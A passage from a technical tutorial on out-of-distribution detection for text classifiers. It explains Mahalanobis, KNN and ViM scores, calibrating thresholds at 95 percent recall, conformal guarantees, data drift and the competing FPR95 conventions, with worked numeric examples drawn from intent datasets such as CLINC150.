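Scores computed from the embedding avoid this blind spot. The detector rejects a new text if its embedding lies too far from those of the training texts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the standard score of this kind in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. They tested it on image classifiers, but the procedure needs only embeddings and labels, so it works on text too.

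### From training embeddings to a score

Developers prepare the detector once, after fine-tuning:

1. They run all $N$ training texts through the classifier and keep each embedding $z_i$ with its label $y_i$.
2. They average the embeddings of each class to get one mean per class, $\mu_c$.
3. They subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences.
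4. They invert $\Sigma$.

With $N_c$ training texts in class $c$, the two estimates are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

For a new text with embedding $z$, the detector computes the squared distance to every class mean, and the negative of the smallest one is the score:

$$d_c(x) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c), \qquad S_M(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$$

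A two-dimensional example shows what the inverse matrix does. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The squared Mahalanobis distance then divides each squared coordinate by its variance and adds the results, so it is $9/4 = 2.25$ for the point (3, 0) and $2.25/0.25 = 9$ for (0, 1.5). The first point is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations out because the class spreads widely in that direction. The second is 3 standard deviations out. If the class is Gaussian, 32 percent of its texts lie beyond a squared distance of 2.25 and only 1 percent lie beyond 9. A threshold that keeps 95 percent of them would be 5.99, so the detector would accept the first point and reject the second.

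The distances are much larger in a real embedding space. By construction, the training texts' squared distances to their own class means average exactly the number of dimensions, which is 768 for the base version of BERT, so a squared distance of 800 may be ordinary.

### The Gaussian assumption

The score treats each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and the same covariance as every other class. Under that model,

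$$\log p(z \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_c(x) + \text{constant}$$

and the constant is the same for all classes because they share $\Sigma$. The smallest distance therefore belongs to the class under which the embedding is most probable.

Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by a link to the softmax classifier. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$d_c(x) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

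The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the densities are converted into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, so the probabilities have the same form as those from a classification head followed by softmax. Since Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, Lee and colleagues reasoned that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians. They need not, because many other distributions lead to the same probabilities.

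They also found that labelling images by the nearest class mean was as accurate as using the softmax output. But a label depends only on differences between distances, and the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ cancels in those differences, so classification accuracy is no evidence about it. The term matters a great deal for OOD detection because it grows as an embedding moves away from all the classes at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied a standard normality test to image embeddings, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class. The score can still work, since a detector needs only a useful ranking, not correct densities.

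In one of the original experiments, with CIFAR-10 photographs as ID and house numbers as OOD, FPR95 was 67.5 percent for MSP and 45.5 percent for the plain Mahalanobis score. Two additions lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6 percent. One was a small change to the pixels of each input, which has no easy counterpart for text because tokens are discrete. The other was a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples.

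### Marginal, partial and relative distance

The marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores the labels and measures the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training embeddings, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$d_0(x) = (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

It comes from *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), which also introduced a partial distance. Any Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the principal directions of the covariance matrix. If $a_i$ is the embedding's deviation from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there, sorted from largest to smallest, then

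$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{768}\frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The partial distance keeps only some of these terms, for example those from the tenth onwards. In experiments on images, the directions with little variance held information critical for detecting anomalies, even though it may be useless for classification. Euclidean distance is much less sensitive to these directions.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative distance, which subtracts the marginal distance from the distance to each class:

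$$S_R(x) = -\min_c\big(d_c(x) - d_0(x)\big)$$

Relative Mahalanobis distance can be interpreted as a likelihood ratio between a model of one class and a background model shared by all classes. It is meant to detect OOD inputs close to the training data, where directions that do not separate the classes can outweigh those that do.

The two-dimensional example shows the effect if we add a second class of the same size, with mean (8, 0) and the same covariance. The global mean is then (4, 0), and the global variances are 20 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second.

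| Embedding | Squared distance to the nearest class | Marginal distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the first class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (4, 0), midway between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| (0, 10) | 400 | 400.8 | −0.8 |

Of the four points, the midway point has the smallest marginal distance, although it belongs to neither class. The plain distance cannot separate that point from (0, 1). The relative distance can, because it cancels any deviation along the second axis, on which the two classes do not differ. It also cancels the deviation of the last point, so the relative distance of an embedding 20 standard deviations from its class is no larger than that of the class mean. The cancellation is rarely this complete in real embeddings, but the example suggests caution about using the relative distance for texts that are very unlike the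 training data.

### A test on three intent datasets

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the score on intent classifiers for dialogue systems. They used three datasets:

- **CLINC150** has 150 intents, 15,000 training utterances, and a test set with 4,500 ID utterances and 1,000 requests that fit none of the intents.
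- **ROSTD** has 30,000 training utterances in 12 classes, which can be merged into 3. Its 3,000 OOD test utterances are mostly subjective, vague or emotional remarks.
- **SNIPS** has seven intents and no OOD texts, so Podolskiy and colleagues repeatedly held out some of the intents as OOD, keeping about three quarters of the data as ID.

Podolskiy and colleagues trained classifiers on the ID intents only and compared Mahalanobis distance with MSP. The text models included simple word counts, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network on fixed word vectors, and base, large and distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa. A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. A third method, previously the best on dialogue data, compared the probabilities that two language models assigned to an utterance, one trained on the ID texts and the other on a noisy copy of them.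 Each result is an average of ten runs.

| Dataset | CNN: AUROC, MSP | CNN: AUROC, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa: AUROC, MSP | RoBERTa: AUROC, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa: FPR95, MSP | RoBERTa: FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 97.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
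| SNIPS | 93.7 | 87.1 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on every dataset. On CLINC150, its AUROC was 98.4 percent, compared with 97.1 for MSP, and it wrongly accepted about 73 of the 1,000 OOD requests instead of MSP's 125. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of score, since replacing the CNN with RoBERTa raised the AUROC of MSP by 3 points. The SNIPS results are the least certain because the difficulty depends on which intents end up in the OOD set. The FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance had a standard deviation of 10.5 points there, nearly as large as its average. With the CNN, Mahalanobis distance was clearly worse than MSP on SNIPS.

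Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the success to the shape of the embedding space. Fine-tuned RoBERTa placed the utterances of each CLINC150 intent in a tight cluster, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the class mean. The class means were almost at right angles to one another, with an average similarity of 0, compared with 0.35 for the CNN. Tight clusters cannot fully explain the success, because on a SNIPS split the CNN's utterances were even closer to their class means, at 0.99.

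They also argue that clusters around 150 class means take up few of the embedding's dimensions, so ID utterances hardly vary in the remaining directions. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that tiny variance, so even a small deviation there counts heavily. When they plotted the terms of the sum for each CLINC150 utterance, the OOD utterances stood out in the terms after the 150th. This pattern appeared only with fine-tuned RoBERTa, not with the CNN or with RoBERTa before fine-tuning. It also fits their finding that every variant of Mahalanobis distance easily beat Euclidean distance.

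The detector's most serious errors on CLINC150 came from mislabelled examples. The dataset counts a request for today's weather forecast as OOD, although it has a weather intent. Most of the other errors involved related intents. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". On SNIPS, detection was difficult when a search for film screenings was ID and a search for creative works was OOD. Better distances may not help much in such cases, because the requests share most of their meaning and the classifier was not trained to tell them apart.

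Podolskiy and colleagues presented their results as a new state of the art in 2021, but they did not include the energy score, which had been published only a year earlier. Ren and colleagues soon obtained a similar ranking with fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150, though with a smaller gap: the AUROC was 97.9 percent for Mahalanobis distance, 97.6 for the relative distance and 97.0 for MSP. The relative distance helped much more on BERT embeddings without fine-tuning, raising the AUROC from 75.5 to 92.0 percent. Later work on text has mostly been about which embedding to use. Podolskiy and colleagues did not vary the embedding within a model.

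### Which layer and which tokens

The embedding usually comes from the marker token in the last layer, because that is the vector the classification head uses. There are reasons to look elsewhere. The last layer has been shaped most directly by the training labels, and the marker's vector need not retain everything that is distinctive about a text. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead averages over the tokens and then over the layers. With $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $T$ tokens and $L$ layers, this average is

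$$\bar z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{\ell,t}$$

Averaging over layers is possible because all layers of a model like BERT produce vectors of the same length.

Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, computed the scores separately at every layer. Their benchmark has more than 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages, with classifiers with 2 to 150 classes. For a sentiment classifier, the best layer depended on the OOD dataset and was rarely the last. A developer who does not know what OOD texts to expect cannot pick the best layer in advance, so the researchers looked for a way to combine the scores from all layers.

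The method computes a text's distance for every layer and class. For each class, it combines the distances across layers into a vector and scores that vector with an ordinary anomaly detector fitted to the training texts' vectors. The final OOD score is the smallest of these scores over the classes. The method needs no OOD examples.

| Average AUROC (%) | Last layer | Plain average of the layers' scores | Isolation forest over the layers | Data depth over the layers |
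|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92 | 74 | 94 | 81 |
| Highest cosine similarity to a training text | 92 | 93 | 94 | 99 |

Data depth measures how central a point is within a cloud of points. MSP and the energy score both averaged 83 percent, so even the plain last-layer distance had a clear advantage on this benchmark. Averaging the Mahalanobis scores over the layers was worse than MSP. The 99 percent is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many combinations that Darrin and colleagues tried on the same test pairs. The same combining step lowered the result for Mahalanobis distance by 11 points. The isolation forest, which measures how few random splits are needed to separate a point from the rest, gave smaller gains but improved both scores.

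### How much data the covariance needs

A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries. Its rank cannot exceed the number of training texts minus the number of classes, so a three-topic classifier needs at least 771 texts for the matrix to have an inverse. A reliable inverse takes many more, because inversion gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, which are hard to estimate from few texts. Sun and colleagues warn that the inverse can be numerically unstable.

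The main reason to share one matrix among the classes is that each class has too few examples to estimate its own. CLINC150 has about 100 training utterances per intent, so a separate matrix for each intent would cover at most 99 of the 768 directions. Pooling all 15,000 utterances solves this problem but assumes that every class has the same shape. Darrin and colleagues define the distance with a separate matrix for each class, which would require some form of regularisation for intents of this size. When Podolskiy and colleagues reduced the training data for CLINC150, the marginal distance, which requires estimating one mean instead of 150, lost less performance than the standard one.

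### The length of the embedding

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why Mahalanobis distance works well on some image models and badly on others of similar accuracy. On one difficult OOD set, its FPR95 was 31.3 percent for a model with 84.5 percent accuracy and 58.2 percent for one with 87.1 percent accuracy. They traced the difference to the lengths of the embeddings. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors of a class have about the same length, close to $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$. The second model's embedding lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and the variances of its classes also differed. Short embeddings tended to get small distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted OOD images with short embeddings, including some of a single plain colour.

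Their remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same with each new input:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

Across 44 image models, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. Only three models did not improve, and two of them came from a training recipe that already produced embeddings of similar length. It therefore seems worth checking how much the lengths vary before expecting a gain on text. RoBERTa's mean embeddings for the CLINC150 intents had an average length of 19.75 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so length varied little between classes, though it could still vary within a class.

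Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, turned the normalisation into an adjustable setting:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta=0$ leaves the embedding as it is and $\beta=1$ scales it to length one. In experiments on image models, Janiak and colleagues found that the best value depends on the model and the dataset. To choose it without OOD examples, they used two properties of the ID embeddings. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an embedding's nearest neighbours spread out. The second is how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest to the smallest. A lower product of the two was associated with a lower FPR95 across models and variants of the distance, and choosing $\beta$ by this product usually worked better than fixing it at 0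 or 1. If the relation holds for text classifiers, developers could use it to judge a fine-tuned model before any OOD text arrives, but Janiak and colleagues found only a correlation among image models.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) kept the normalised distance and added a term for the variance of an image's distances to the class means. An ID image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, which makes the variance high. An OOD image's distances are often more even. Kim and Yoon explain this with neural collapse, a tendency of long-trained classifiers to gather each class tightly around its mean and to spread the means evenly. With the added term, the detector beat the other Mahalanobis methods they compared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

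This idea helps little when a classifier has only two classes. The variance of the two distances is $(d_1-d_2)^2/4$, and the quadratic term cancels in $d_1-d_2$ as before. This leaves only the confidence of the Gaussian classifier, which is close to the information MSP already uses.

### Distance to the nearest training texts

The KNN distance needs no class means, covariance or Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues normalise every embedding to length one, store those of the training set, and sort them by their distance from the new input. With $\hat z_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th nearest, the score is

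$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

A nearby training embedding shows that training covered the region, and using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less dependent on a single odd example. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding this distance matches the best possible decision rule based on an estimated density if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID inputs are rare, a condition that real OOD inputs seldom meet.

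Leaving out the normalisation raised FPR95 by 61 points on an ImageNet classifier, because ID embeddings were longer than OOD embeddings and therefore farther from one another. Sun and colleagues chose $k$ by validation, using 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CLINC150 has 100 training utterances per intent, so any $k$ above 100 would measure the distance to some other intent. Storage grows with the training set. The CLINC150 detector would hold 15,000 vectors, about 11.5 million numbers, while the Mahalanobis version needs about 0.7 million for its means and matrix. But Sun and colleagues got almost the same results on ImageNet with a random 1 percent of the training images and a $k$ of 10.

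On the same image networks, KNN distance had a lower average FPR95 than Mahalanobis distance, 29.2 against 37.9 percent for CIFAR-10 and 54.7 against 87.4 percent for ImageNet. Müller and Hein found the opposite with their 44 models, where the averages were 48.9 percent for KNN, 42.5 percent for plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9 percent for the normalised version. Normalisation may explain some of KNN's early advantage, since the standard Mahalanobis score does not use it. It does not explain all of the advantage, because KNN also had a lower FPR95, 38.5 against 63.2 percent, than a detector that applied Mahalanobis distance to normalised embeddings from a network with a different training objective. The ranking of the two distances evidently depends on the network.

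For vectors of length one, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$, so KNN with $k=1$ gives the same ranking of texts as the highest cosine similarity. The cosine results of Darrin and colleagues therefore also apply to nearest-neighbour distance on text. At the last layer, cosine similarity tied with Mahalanobis distance at 92 percent.

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) avoids the Gaussian assumption in another way, by applying data depth to embeddings averaged over all layers. Its version of depth projects the training embeddings and the new one onto many random directions, finds the share of training embeddings on the less populated side of the new one in each direction, and averages these shares. A text whose embedding lies in the middle of the training embeddings gets a value near one half, and a text whose embedding lies outside them gets a value near zero.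 Over more than 51,000 configurations, the method scored 3 AUROC points higher than the best earlier methods. But on the larger benchmark of Darrin and colleagues, the same combination averaged 74 percent, behind MSP and well behind Mahalanobis distance at the last layer.

### ViM: embeddings and logits together

The distance scores ignore the classification head, and the logit scores of a three-topic classifier ignore the 765 independent directions in which an embedding can move without changing a logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two sources in one score:

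1. They shift the embedding space so that the head's constants $b$ disappear from the formula for the logits.
2. They find the directions in which the shifted training embeddings are largest, and call the space these span the principal space.
3. For a new input they take the residual $r$, the part of the shifted embedding that lies outside the principal space.
4. They multiply the length of $r$ by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the largest logit on the training data.
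5. They add this number to the logits as if it belonged to one more class, a "virtual" OOD class, and compute the softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the OOD score.

Wang and colleagues show that the ranking is the same as that of a simpler expression, which in the orientation used here is

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_E(x) - \alpha\lVert r\rVert$$

The ViM score is the negative energy minus a penalty called the virtual logit. The penalty is proportional to the length of the residual, the part of the embedding that is unusual among training data. The headline about a cabinet reshuffle had logits of 8, 1 and 0 and a negative energy of 8.00. If its virtual logit is also 8, its ViM score is 0. A foreign text with the same logits but a residual twice as long would have a virtual logit of 16 and a ViM score of −8.

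With an ImageNet classifier, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9 percent across four OOD datasets, against 86.6 percent for the best competing method. In the later comparison by Müller and Hein, however, its average FPR95 was 41.9 percent, about the same as plain Mahalanobis distance and 7 points worse than the normalised version. For text, ViM looks most useful for classifiers with two classes, such as spam filters. With two classes, the energy score ranks texts almost exactly as MSP does, so any real difference between ViM and MSP has to come from the residual.

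## Setting the threshold at 95 percent recall and measuring errors

The three scores have very different scales. Maximum softmax probability never exceeds 1, while an in-distribution headline may have a negative energy of 8 and a negative squared Mahalanobis distance of −800. None of these scales has a built-in cutoff for in-distribution text, so developers set the threshold using the scores of texts they know are in-distribution.

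### From scores to a threshold

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take ID texts that played no part in training, and compute the score of each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Put the threshold $\lambda$ at the fifth percentile, so that 5 percent of the scores lie below it.
4. Score a set of OOD texts and count how many reach the threshold. Their share is FPR95.

For example, a detector that must keep 95 percent of 20 held-out headlines may reject one. The two lowest headline scores are 3.1 and 4.6, so with the threshold at 4.6 the detector rejects the headline at 3.1 and keeps the other 19. Ten OOD texts score 1.9, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.4, 5.2, 6.0 and 7.1. The detector wrongly accepts the last three because they exceed 4.6, so FPR95 is 30 percent.

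The threshold does not depend on the OOD texts. A developer can complete the first three steps before seeing any OOD text, and the fourth only tests the threshold on one particular set of OOD texts. The choice of 95 percent is arbitrary, as Liu and colleagues ask only for a threshold that accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

The threshold has to be set on held-out ID texts because fine-tuning fits the classifier to its training texts. Training texts usually get higher probabilities than new headlines and lie closer to their class means. A threshold set on them would be too high and would reject more than 5 percent of new ID headlines.

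*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) describes the typical benchmark, in which researchers train on one part of the ID dataset and evaluate the score on the rest together with an OOD dataset. They usually set the threshold and measure recall on the same ID test texts, so recall is 95 percent by construction. The operator of a deployed system has to set the threshold on other texts before the traffic arrives. Recall on that traffic may be 93 or 97 percent, and the share of OOD texts accepted as ID rises or falls with it.

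### How far recall strays from 95 percent

Suppose the operator has $n$ held-out texts. Each of them falls below the true fifth percentile with probability 0.05, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n \times 0.05 \times 0.95}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the standard deviation of their share:

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}$$

A threshold set at 95 percent recall on a sample of held-out texts has a true recall that varies around 95 percent. The standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 held-out texts, 1.0 with 500 and 0.3 with 5,000. Halving it takes four times as many texts.

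The exact distribution is also known. If the threshold is the $j$-th lowest of $n$ held-out scores, the share of future ID texts that it rejects follows a Beta distribution:

$$R \sim \text{Beta}(j,\; n+1-j), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{j}{n+1}$$

We can see why by replacing each score with the share of all ID texts that score lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $R$ is the $j$-th smallest of $n$ of them. The result holds for any score if ties are rare. Novello and colleagues confirmed it on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They drew 53 separate sets of 10,000, used each to set a threshold that should reject 10 percent, and measured the share rejected among the remaining photographs. The 53 results scattered around 10 percent as the formula predicts.

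With 100 held-out texts and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the formula puts recall between 90 and 98 percent in 19 cases out of 20. This makes FPR95 uncertain too, and its range can be wider. In the worked example, lowering the threshold by one rank, from 4.6 to 3.1, accepts three more foreign texts, with scores of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.4, and doubles the false positive rate from 30 to 60 percent.

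The limited size of the OOD set and randomness in training also add noise to a benchmark result. With CLINC150's 1,000 OOD requests, an FPR95 of 12.5 percent has a standard error of about 1 point. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned ten RoBERTa classifiers on CLINC150, and the FPR95 of MSP had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across them, although the test texts were the same each time. A comparison between two classifiers based on one training run each can therefore mislead even if the test set is large.

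### A guarantee, and how drift breaks it

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out data to guarantee a bound on a finished model's error rate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies the standard method to an OOD threshold. Its scores are high for unfamiliar inputs, and the cut-off is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest of $N$ held-out scores. A new ID input then stays within the cut-off with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If high scores mark familiar text instead, the same rule sets $\lambda$ to the $\lfloor\alpha(N+1)\rfloor$-th smallest score.

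For the 20 headlines and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\alpha(N+1)$ is 1.05, so the threshold is the lowest score, 3.1. By the Beta formula, this threshold rejects 1/21 of new headlines on average, or 4.8 percent. The plain fifth percentile gave the second-lowest score, 4.6, which rejects 2/21 on average, or 9.5 percent, although it rejected only 5 percent of the sample. The guarantee comes with a high error on the foreign texts here, 60 percent at 3.1. With 5,000 held-out texts, the two rules pick the 250th-lowest and the 251st-lowest score, which makes little difference.

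The same calculation gives every text a p-value, which is the share of familiar texts that look at least as strange:

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Rejecting texts with $u(x) \le 0.05$ is the same as using the conformal threshold. In the example, a foreign text that scores 2.8 has a p-value of 1/21, and one that scores 3.5 has 2/21. Unlike raw scores, p-values mean the same thing for MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance.

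The guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets that the operator might have drawn, so any one threshold may still reject more than 5 percent of ID texts. An operator who wants more certainty can choose a lower threshold. With 500 held-out texts, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 25th-lowest score. Using the 19th-lowest instead gives about a 90 percent chance that the threshold keeps at least 95 percent of ID texts.

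Novello and colleagues apply a correction of this kind to benchmark results, so that with 99 percent confidence the evaluation does not understate how many ID inputs a detector rejects. On image benchmarks, it usually lowered AUROC by one to two points. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and similar photographs as the OOD set, AUROC fell from 87.7 to 86.6 percent for MSP and from 90.7 to 89.7 percent for KNN distance. The correction is larger than many of the gaps between methods, and they note that the best method often leads by only a fraction of a percentage point. However, the correction moves all methods' scores in the same direction, so it changes their ranking much less than the scores themselves.

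Conformal guarantees require the held-out texts and future ID texts to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Live traffic often changes in ways that violate this. Baran and colleagues list user behaviour, legal regulations, market trends and seasons among the causes. If the scores of ID headlines are normally distributed and drop by half a standard deviation after an election brings in new names, a threshold that used to reject 5 percent of them rejects 12.6 percent. If the scores rise instead, the threshold is lower than it needs to be for 95 percent recall, and more out-of-distribution texts pass than necessary.

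Recall can also change when the mix of topics changes, even if the headlines within each topic look the same. Suppose the detector keeps 98 percent of politics headlines, 96 percent of sport and 86 percent of business, and the three topics make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the traffic. Overall recall is 95 percent. In a financial crisis, the traffic might shift to 30 percent politics, 20 percent sport and 50 percent business, and recall would drop to 91.6 percent. A separate threshold for each class would prevent this, but it needs enough held-out texts per class. CLINC150 has 3,000 ID validation utterances for 150 intents, an average of 20 each, which is the same small number as in the worked example.

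An operator cannot detect drift from the rejection rate alone, because the rate also rises when more OOD texts arrive. Human reviewers can tell the two cases apart by reading the rejected texts. To reset the threshold, the operator then needs a fresh sample of ID texts from all traffic, not just from the rejected texts, which all have low scores.

### Two conventions under one name

FPR95 has a second meaning in the literature, because a false positive rate depends on which class counts as positive. So far that has been ID. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold is set so that the detector rejects 95 percent of OOD texts, and FPR95 is the share of ID texts it wrongly rejects.

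Suppose the other 18 headlines in the worked example all score above 7.1. Detecting at least 95 percent of the ten foreign texts requires detecting all ten, so the threshold must be just above 7.1. This threshold rejects two of the 20 headlines, those scoring 3.1 and 4.6, for an error of 10 percent. With ID as the positive class, the error on the same 30 scores was 30 percent.

Liu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, and so do Novello and colleagues. The abbreviation FAR95 also has two meanings. Chen and colleagues use it for the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts, while Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, use it for the share of ID texts that the detector rejects. Baran and colleagues do not name the positive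 class, but it is probably ID because their scores express confidence that a text is ID.

Podolskiy and colleagues report the error under both conventions. These are their averages for four detectors on CLINC150, in percent:

| Detector | AUROC | ID rejected when 95% of OOD is caught | OOD accepted when 95% of ID is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, MSP | 91.5 | 31.7 | 43.9 |
| Ratio of two language models | 91.4 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
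| CNN, MSP | 94.1 | 26.4 | 24.4 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis distance | 95.2 | 16.4 | 27.8 |

The threshold can be set to catch 95 percent of OOD requests or to keep 95 percent of ID requests. For the classifier that uses only word counts, the error rate is 31.7 percent under one convention and 43.9 percent under the other. No fixed correction converts one into the other, and the ranking of methods can change. With the CNN, Mahalanobis distance is ten points better than MSP under the OOD convention and three points worse under the ID convention. The ratio of two language models does better than the word counts under the ID convention and worse under the OOD convention.

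The flips happen because the conventions depend on opposite tails of the scores. A threshold that keeps 95 percent of ID texts falls among the strangest-looking ones, so a score does badly if a few ID texts look very strange. If the threshold is instead set to catch 95 percent of OOD texts, it falls among the most familiar-looking of them, and a score does badly if a few look entirely normal. The table suggests that the CNN's Mahalanobis distance rarely makes an OOD request look normal but gives some ID requests large distances.

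Hendrycks and colleagues defend the OOD convention because catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be very valuable. The convention suits an operator for whom missing a foreign text is the worse mistake. They report their text results at 90 percent recall instead of 95. When the MSP of their newsgroup classifier catches 90 percent of the foreign texts, it also wrongly flags 42.4 percent of the familiar ones.

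An operator needs a sample of OOD texts to find the threshold that catches 95 percent of them, so ID data alone is not enough. A threshold that catches 95 percent of film reviews may catch a much smaller share of tweets. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) suggest using misclassified held-out ID inputs in place of OOD examples, and choosing the threshold that best separates them from correctly classified ones. They measured detection error, the average of the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted. For the MSP of three image networks, thresholds chosen this way had an error of about 12 percent, only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points higher than thresholds calibrated on real OOD images.

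The threshold from mislabelled images was higher than the best one for OOD images in all their tests, so it tends to reject too much. On text, mistakes may be hard to use as a stand-in for OOD examples, because a good fine-tuned classifier makes few of them. Baran and colleagues' sports classifier was 97.5 percent accurate on its test posts, and at that rate it would make about 11 mistakes on its 432 validation posts.

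### When foreign texts are rare

The reviewers' workload depends on how common OOD texts are, although FPR95 does not. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are OOD and FPR95 is 35.8 percent, a value from the benchmark of Baran and colleagues. The detector rejects 5 percent of the 9,900 ID texts, which is 495, and 64.2 percent of the 100 OOD texts, which is 64. The reviewers therefore receive 559 texts, of which only 64 are OOD. The classifier labels the other 36 OOD texts.

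If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is OOD and FPR95 is $f$, the share of rejected texts that are OOD is

$$\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table gives the results for 10,000 inputs and the same FPR95 of 35.8 percent.

| OOD share of traffic | Texts rejected | OOD texts among them | OOD share of rejections | OOD texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 506 | 6 | 1% | 4 |
| 1% | 559 | 64 | 11% | 36 |
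| 10% | 1,092 | 642 | 59% | 358 |
| 50% | 3,460 | 3,210 | 93% | 1,790 |

A better score would hardly reduce the reviewers' work when foreign texts are rare. At 1 percent OOD traffic, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would send them 595 texts, 495 of them familiar, because the 95 percent setting flags 5 percent of familiar texts whatever the score. A better score would reduce the number of foreign texts that get a label, in this case from 36 to none.

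An operator who finds 495 reviews of ID texts too many can raise recall to 99 percent, which cuts them to 99. The lower threshold also accepts more OOD texts, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many. The operator needs the false positive rate at 99 percent recall, which requires more held-out data because only 1 percent of the ID scores lie below that threshold. Some reviews of ID texts are still useful, because with a score such as MSP, the ID texts below the threshold include many that the classifier would have mislabelled.

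### AUROC and AUPR

AUROC summarises all thresholds at once. Lower the threshold step by step, and at each step plot the share of ID texts accepted against the share of OOD texts accepted. The result is the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. FPR95 is one point on this curve, and it limits the area only loosely. Because the curve never falls, an FPR95 of $f$ implies

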